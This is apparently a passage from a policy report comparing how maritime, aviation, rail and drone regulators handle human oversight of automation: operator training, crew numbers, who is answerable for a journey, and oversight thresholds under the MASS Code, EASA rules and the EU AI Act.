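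Regulators in several sectors expect people who oversee automation to be trained. The MASS Code has provisions on the competence of remote operators, and EASA counts training as part of human oversight. But the regulators disagree on what qualifications these people need. The MASS Code defines a remote operator as a qualified person, while the FAA's proposal would not require drone coordinators to hold a pilot's certificate.

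### What has stayed put

Each sector, and often each country, still sets its own crew numbers. European airliners need two pilots, American trains generally need two crew members, and European metros can run with no crew on board. In shipping, the IMO's MASS Code harmonises the paperwork but leaves the number to the flag state. If a remote centre operates ships under three flags, each ship needs its own crewing document, and all three states have to approve the centre's plan for sharing out the watches.

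Regulators have not harmonised who is responsible for a journey. Ships still have a master and airliners a pilot in command, but a metro or an autonomous drone flight may have no such person. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers people who can oversee a system, but it does not make any of them answerable for the whole journey. EASA offers its questions to regulators in Asia and the Pacific as "practical reference points" and does not expect them to copy one model.

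The threshold for human oversight also still differs by sector. Oversight changes on railways when equipment takes over watching the track, and in EU drone law when the pilot can no longer intervene, while the MASS Code always requires someone to be ready to take over. The AI Act could have set a common threshold, but it makes oversight depend on risk and context and leaves most transport to sector rules. EU regulators will face the question again when they write binding rules for level 3 AI in aircraft and for main-line trains above GoA2.
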